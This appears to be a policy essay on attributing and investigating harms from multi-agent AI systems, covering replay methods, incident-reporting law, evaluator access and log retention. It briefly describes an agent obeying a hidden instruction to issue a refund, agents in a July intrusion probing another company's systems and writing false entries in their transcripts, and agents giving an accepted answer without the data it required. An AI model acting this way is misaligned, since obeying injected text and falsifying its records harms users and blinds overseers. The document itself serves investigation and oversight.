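Some benchmarks allow more than one answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts several steps as contributing to a failure and also scores the reasons a model gives. *AgentSoV* (2026) includes a test in which several faults can interact and a system must name them all. GPT-5.5's first choice was usually one of the faults, but it named the exact set in only 8.3% of cases, no better than the 9.0% expected from random guessing. The study's own specialised method did so in 46.8%.

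### Changing a step and running it again

*Causal Agent Replay* resamples each step in turn and measures how often the harm still follows. In one example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to comply, and issues the refund at the next step. Resampling the decision often prevents the refund, but resampling after that point makes little difference.

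With this method, an agent that chooses again at step 2 also makes fresh choices at steps 3, 4 and 5. An irrelevant early step can then seem important because the rerun gave the agent another chance at a later one. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore attributes the outcome to the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes it. For the fraudulent invoice, that step is the approval, which was the last chance to prevent the harm. The Who&When rule is also valid, but it identifies the first chance, which was the request.

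When two steps are jointly needed, the method can also divide the credit using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. In one of its tests, harm occurs only if two steps both go wrong. The published total implies that each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses afresh:

| Steps kept as recorded | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |
| One | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

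Keeping either step alone as recorded adds 21 percentage points, and then keeping the other adds another 70. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives each step 45.5 points. The method's own estimates were 44 and 45. As with the two bidding programs, the equal split is a convention.

Evidence for the method is still limited. Its author tested it only on small artificial models with a known cause, which shows that the calculations work but doesn't show that the method can explain a real incident. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that neither this work nor DoVer reports how closely its restored runs match the originals.

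DoVer, Ma and colleagues' system, tests a suspected cause of failure by trying to repair it. It divides a failed session into attempts and asks a model what went wrong in each. It then rewrites an instruction or plan at the suspected point of failure and continues the session from a saved state three times. If at least two of the three runs succeed, the suspected cause counts as validated. About 18% of the repaired runs succeeded on tasks from Who&When, and 49% on a set of mathematics problems.

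Between 29% and 67% of the suspicions remained inconclusive, often because the agents could not follow the new instruction. DoVer told one browsing agent to jump to the end of a web page, but the agent had no tool for this, so it scrolled down one screen instead. The agent's tools were the problem in three of the inconclusive cases, which DoVer could solve after the researchers added such a tool and improved the agent's handling of PDF files.

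Requiring two successes out of three is also a fairly weak test. A useless repair would pass it 35% of the time if the task would succeed 40% of the time anyway, and about 3% of the time if the task would succeed 10% of the time, so investigators need to know how often the task succeeds without any repair. Even a repair that works does not prove that the edited step caused the failure, because good advice can help an agent recover from a mistake made elsewhere. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each make the same task succeed.

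### Does a fix beat trying again?

To test whether repairs succeed through luck, Luan and colleagues compared several kinds of repair with simply starting again, using the same 536 failures for each.

| What they tried | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again with no new information | 3 | 6.9% |
| Start again after the agents reviewed their own answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Start again with advice from a critic agent | 3 | 3.7% |
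| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at a step with visible symptoms, with matching advice | 1 | 20.1% |

The targeted repair succeeded nearly three times as often as starting again, even though it had one attempt instead of three. General reflection and criticism did no better than an ordinary rerun. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from choosing the right step and how much from giving the right advice. Giving the same advice at a random step would help to separate the two. The targeted repair also left four fifths of the failures unrepaired, and all the agents ran on one model.

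The same study shows how easily luck can mislead in the other direction. The researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each under the same settings, and 39 of them failed at least once. An engineer who had changed a prompt before those repeats could easily have blamed the change.

Agents may give the accepted answer even though the original fault remains. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but the agents never obtained the weather records. In a plain rerun, the score changed from failure to success because they gave the accepted answer of 30%, but they still had no records and admitted that they had relied on general historical patterns.

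### Harm without a faulty agent

Sometimes no agent makes a mistake for these methods to find. When Firm B received ten times too many chips, its buying agent and the agent that changed the order form both passed the but-for test, yet each did its job sensibly. The harm happened because the form accepted an order based on an old version of the form.

Investigators can test this kind of explanation by changing the agents and the rules separately. If a different model replaces the buying agent but still reads once and then submits, the same two of the six possible sequences of steps go wrong. If the form rejects submissions based on an old version, none of the six goes wrong. When the harm persists with every competent replacement for the agents but disappears after a change to the rules, the rules are the better thing to fix.

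An agent could also reread the form just before submitting it. That would make the error rarer but would not prevent it, because the other agent might still change the form between the rereading and the submission. People wrote the rules, so someone may still be responsible for the harm even if investigators find that no agent was at fault.

Such failures appear to be common. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) summarises a study of more than 1,600 transcripts in which poor coordination and weak system design did as much harm as the errors of individual models. Agents can also pass on problems through the work they share. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they began each repair with a clean copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs. An investigator who examined only the step that failed might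 blame an agent for a problem already in the code it received. If a benchmark requires the name of one agent, "the form" or "the inherited code" cannot count as a correct answer.

### Simulated markets and populations

Rules are hard to test when the harm involves hundreds of agents, because investigators can seldom rerun every agent. They can instead build a simulated market or population, change one rule and see whether the harm disappears.

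In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published a simulation of an auction in which programs made random bids and offers, restricted only from trading at a loss. The market still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, much as markets with human traders did. The rules of the auction could therefore produce an orderly result even if the traders had no strategy.

The same experiment illustrates the main objection to simulations, which is that they can reproduce the right pattern for the wrong reason. A market filled with skilful, calculating traders would also have been efficient, and a researcher who built one might have taken its match with human markets as evidence that people calculate skilfully. The simulated flash crash has the same weakness.

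To separate rival explanations, researchers need a situation in which the explanations predict different things. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten did this for the random traders in 1997 by identifying patterns of supply and demand in which random bidding would not bring prices close to the level economic theory predicts. For a simulated crash, a good test would be whether the model also reproduces details its builders did not use, such as which firms withdrew first. The simulated market should also not crash when given the conditions of a stressful day without a crash. A match with the real crash is much weaker evidence if the builders had to adjust many settings to produce it.

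A developer that has preserved a model can run the original participant in a simulation, which is an advantage over simulations of human markets. Investigators still need substitutes for the customers, suppliers and other outsiders. If they use language models as substitutes, the models' training data may include accounts of the incident, and the models may reproduce what those accounts describe. Investigators could help to rule this out by changing the names, dates and products, then checking whether the harm still appears.

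## Who must keep the records and who may read them

To rerun an agent with one message removed, investigators need the message, the transcript and usually the model. When the agents belong to different companies, someone first has to find out who holds each of these, negotiate what outsiders may read, protect trade secrets and persuade employees to talk. Better software does little to shorten this work.

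### Delays before the analysis starts

Suppose Firm B wants to know why 4,000 chips arrived instead of 400. It has its own buying agent's transcript, but another company hosts the order form, and the two firms' agents run on models from different developers. Firm B can ask each company for its logs, but any of them can refuse unless a contract or a court requires it to share them. Their lawyers will probably want to know whether Firm B plans to sue.

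OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their records seven days after the July 2026 intrusion ended, and the METR and Redwood team published 25 days after finishing a first draft. The team spent part of that time gathering more evidence and part drafting and redacting, but the dates do not show how long each took. OpenAI had agreed to a limited investigation. Investigators who had to go to court for the transcripts would probably have waited much longer.

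Employees can be hard to question even when their company cooperates. OpenAI's *raising concerns policy* lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Such rules are common and protect real secrets, but they also give an engineer who overlooked a warning another reason to keep quiet. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to act. It does not protect what they tell private evaluators.

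### Inquiries without blame

Air accident investigators have dealt with reluctant witnesses for decades, mainly by separating the search for causes from the search for someone to punish. The EU's Regulation 996/2010 gives investigators immediate access to flight recorders and the right to question witnesses. Article 14 restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit voice recordings for anything other than the investigation. A court or other competent authority can release them only if it decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to this and future investigations. In the United States, nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

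Investigations are slow even with these protections. Under the European regulation, a final report is due within 12 months if possible, and a progress statement on each anniversary if not. The American board typically takes 12 to 24 months. International rules give the countries involved 60 days to comment on a draft.

A no-blame inquiry can finish long before the courts do. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, and searchers did not recover its recorders until May 2011. French investigators published their final report on 5 July 2012, just over three years after the crash but only 14 months after the recorders were recovered. A Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter in April 2023, almost 14 years after the crash, and prosecutors appealed. Airlines could act on the report's recommendations about pilot training without waiting for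 a verdict.

In its enforcement inquiry into Knight Capital, the SEC could demand documents, and it uncovered ignored warnings and missing controls that the firm had not mentioned. However, anyone who might face a penalty has good reason to say little and to speak through a lawyer. Negotiating a settlement also prolongs an inquiry.

Reporting can also work without blame. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to EU aviation rules that combine mandatory and voluntary reporting of safety problems, remove identifying details, and protect the people who report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. A similar approach to AI incidents would probably produce franker accounts from engineers, but it would not compensate victims or deter careless companies, so enforcement would still be needed.

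### Logging and reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. Four provisions matter most here:

- **Article 12** requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, says otherwise.
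- **Article 26(6)** puts much the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.
- **Article 73** requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities.

A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must normally report the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or the disruption of infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps protect evidence, because engineers often want to install a fix first.

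The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the logging and retention duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The duty to report incidents under article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths*. That is at least 16 months before the duty to keep the logs that would explain them. The rules that define high-risk systems are also in the postponed chapter, so it is debatable how much article 73 can require before those rules apply.

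The logging duties are also quite general and do not specify fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or delegation between agents. If an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually, the six months may run out before anyone notices.

### The code of practice and SB 53

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how they comply. Commitment 9 of the code sets deadlines for a first report and calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signatories keep the documentation for at least five years.

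Reports under the code should include the chain of events and an analysis of root causes. Commenting on a 2025 draft, Ezell and colleagues observed that the EU had not described how to do such an analysis or what information to base it on. The code does recognise that nobody can reconstruct an incident purely from information gathered afterwards.

SB 53 requires less. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it does not have to include any logs. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

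| | AI Act, high-risk systems | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers and deployers | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Retention | Logs for at least six months | Incident documentation for at least five years | No duty to keep agents' logs |
| First report | Within 2, 10 or 15 days | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
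| Start date | Reports: 2 August 2026. Logs: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Article 55: 2 August 2025. EU enforcement: 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| Harm between different firms' agents | Covered if a high-risk system led to serious harm, even indirectly | Covered if a signatory's model led to serious harm, even indirectly | Covered only within a narrow definition |
| Power to obtain and join records | Authorities can demand each firm's logs, but nothing makes the logs compatible | The EU's AI Office can demand information, mainly from model developers | No body has this task |

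The code's five-day limit applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, so it fits an event like the July intrusion fairly well. But most of those agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, and the Act's duties mainly concern models on the European market. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. The false entries that agents put in their transcripts might qualify under another category, for models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, but only if the entries also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

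The chip order would almost certainly fall outside all three. Buying chips is not a high-risk use, and an unwanted delivery is unlikely to count as serious harm to property.

A serious incident could go unreported if it arose from dealings between two firms' agents. Article 73 requires a report once the provider has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. If Firm A's log contains a harmless offer and Firm B's contains a reasonable order, each firm may have no reason to suspect its own agent. An authority could demand both logs, but it would first need to know that the two agents had dealt with each other. Financial regulators built the Consolidated Audit Trail partly to avoid requesting records from each firm separately, and none of these three rules creates anything similar for agents.

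### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Outsiders have recently gained more access to AI companies through private agreements. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) summarises that arrangement. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these arrangements, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms.

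| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, with no end date announced | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in set categories and decides what falls within them | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |
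| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

All three evaluators can disclose when redactions affect their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

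Redaction was less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the companies removed anything important to its conclusions. The exercise also shows that rival developers will give the same outside group access. If agents from two of these companies harmed someone together, METR would be well placed to compare the records, provided both companies released it from its duty of confidentiality.

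The restriction on employees' statements could be a serious problem in an incident inquiry. In 2010, regulators learned from interviews why trading firms had withdrawn from the market, which they could not have learned from the order records. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI could keep an engineer's account of a missed warning out of the report by declining to attest to it, unless Apollo could confirm the account some other way. Apollo could reveal that OpenAI had declined.

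Conversations with employees may also be hard to arrange. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee contacts Apollo without being approved in advance by OpenAI, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that employees help outsiders see what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

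Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It cannot publish results about internal-only models. About 95% of the agents in the July incident ran on such a model, so most of what Transluce learned from testing that model would stay private. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on safety, would receive the complete findings.

Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the pilot's scope within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted it as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo fears the limits could leave it unable to reach a finding. Because the access is voluntary, Apollo can complain publicly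 but cannot make OpenAI grant more.

No law required either company to start these programmes. Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI's terms but welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do. The programmes assess continuing risks rather than particular incidents, but a team that already has passes, computers and an agreed way to settle disputes could start investigating an incident much sooner than one that had to negotiate all this afterwards.

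Who pays the evaluators is another concern. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot beyond its computing costs. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

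The US government has so far relied on promises from companies. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments. Because the Accord is voluntary, an auditor's access will depend largely on the contract each company signs.

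### The dispute over retention

Investigators want complete logs because they cannot know in advance which message will matter. A supplier's note that looks trivial in March may explain a disastrous order in September. Storing the text also costs very little.

People and firms often don't want their conversations stored, because the records can leak and may include health problems, passwords or legal advice. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. Under that standard, the chance that an investigator might one day want a record is a weak reason to keep it, unless another law requires it to be kept.

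Courts can also order companies to disclose stored records for purposes that users never expected. In May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in copyright lawsuits. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy promises. The obligation ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Most of the people who had those conversations presumably had no connection with the lawsuits.

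Businesses worry about trade secrets too. Ashish Nagar, head of the software company Level AI, said in CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* that companies will need control over how their data is used and stored. Some contracts forbid the model's developer to keep any prompts or answers. Under such a contract, Firm A's scaffold in the chip order could still keep its own log. But investigators would not have the developer's record of the same model calls, which they need to check whether someone has altered that log.

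*Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that an attacker might cause an incident at a company to force its secrets into the resulting report. The paper therefore separates the evidence a company should keep from the part it should disclose. Much of the conflict over keeping records is about who will read them, so restricting access can meet some of the objections without deleting anything.

### Partial solutions and what they lose

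Under **short retention with a preservation order**, companies delete logs after a set period, but if an incident occurs, someone orders them to keep everything they still have. US law already lets authorities require providers of communications and online storage to preserve records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a court order. Companies also issue such orders internally, as "legal holds", and under OpenAI's policy, failing to keep records under a hold is misconduct.

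However, the order cannot recover records that a company has already deleted. The table applies three retention periods to the July incident, assuming that OpenAI had stopped all deletion on 20 July, when it and Hugging Face connected their records.

| Retention period | Oldest surviving record | What investigators would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 13 July | Nearly all of the intrusion |
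| 30 days | 20 June | The first signs of the message board, and agents' probing of Hugging Face in May |
| Six months | 20 January | Nothing that has come to light so far |

Keeping logs for thirty days would have preserved those from the period that the METR and Redwood team studied, but not those of the earlier behaviour that might explain what happened. A company that does not know its agents were involved in an incident will also keep deleting logs on schedule. For several days in July, Hugging Face could not have told anyone whose logs to preserve.

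A company can seal its logs by encrypting them and splitting the key between itself, its customer and an independent custodian, so that any two of them together can open the logs. This protects against a curious employee or a thief who steals only the files. But nobody can routinely search sealed logs for signs of trouble, so a monitor has to examine them before the company seals them. If two of the three lose their parts of the key, the evidence is gone. A court can still order the parties to open the logs for an unrelated lawsuit.

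Under tiered access, the public gets a summary, evaluators see more, and a regulator or court can see everything. *Beyond Predictable Paths* similarly suggests using broad categories instead of free text in reports meant for wide release. If only one chip buyer had an incident in a given month, for example, a narrow category could identify that buyer. But broad categories omit details that researchers need to compare incidents, and each restriction on access leaves fewer people able to catch an investigator's mistake.

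A company could delete the text of messages after, say, six months but keep their identifiers, times and fingerprints for several years. Investigators could then still see that Firm A's message reached Firm B's agent before that agent placed the order. If Firm A had kept a copy of the message, they could use the fingerprint to check whether the copy was genuine. Without a copy, nobody could tell whether the message contained an offer, a threat or a mistake. Even without the text, a list of who contacted whom can reveal a merger or a medical appointment.

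For agents that trade with other firms, it is probably most sensible to keep sealed text for at least six months and links for several years, and to let a neutral investigator read both firms' records after an incident. The firms should not read each other's reasoning traces, which might reveal the highest price a firm was willing to pay. Private conversations with a chatbot should be kept for less time because they are more personal and usually affect fewer outsiders, although this means some incidents will come to light after the evidence has been deleted.
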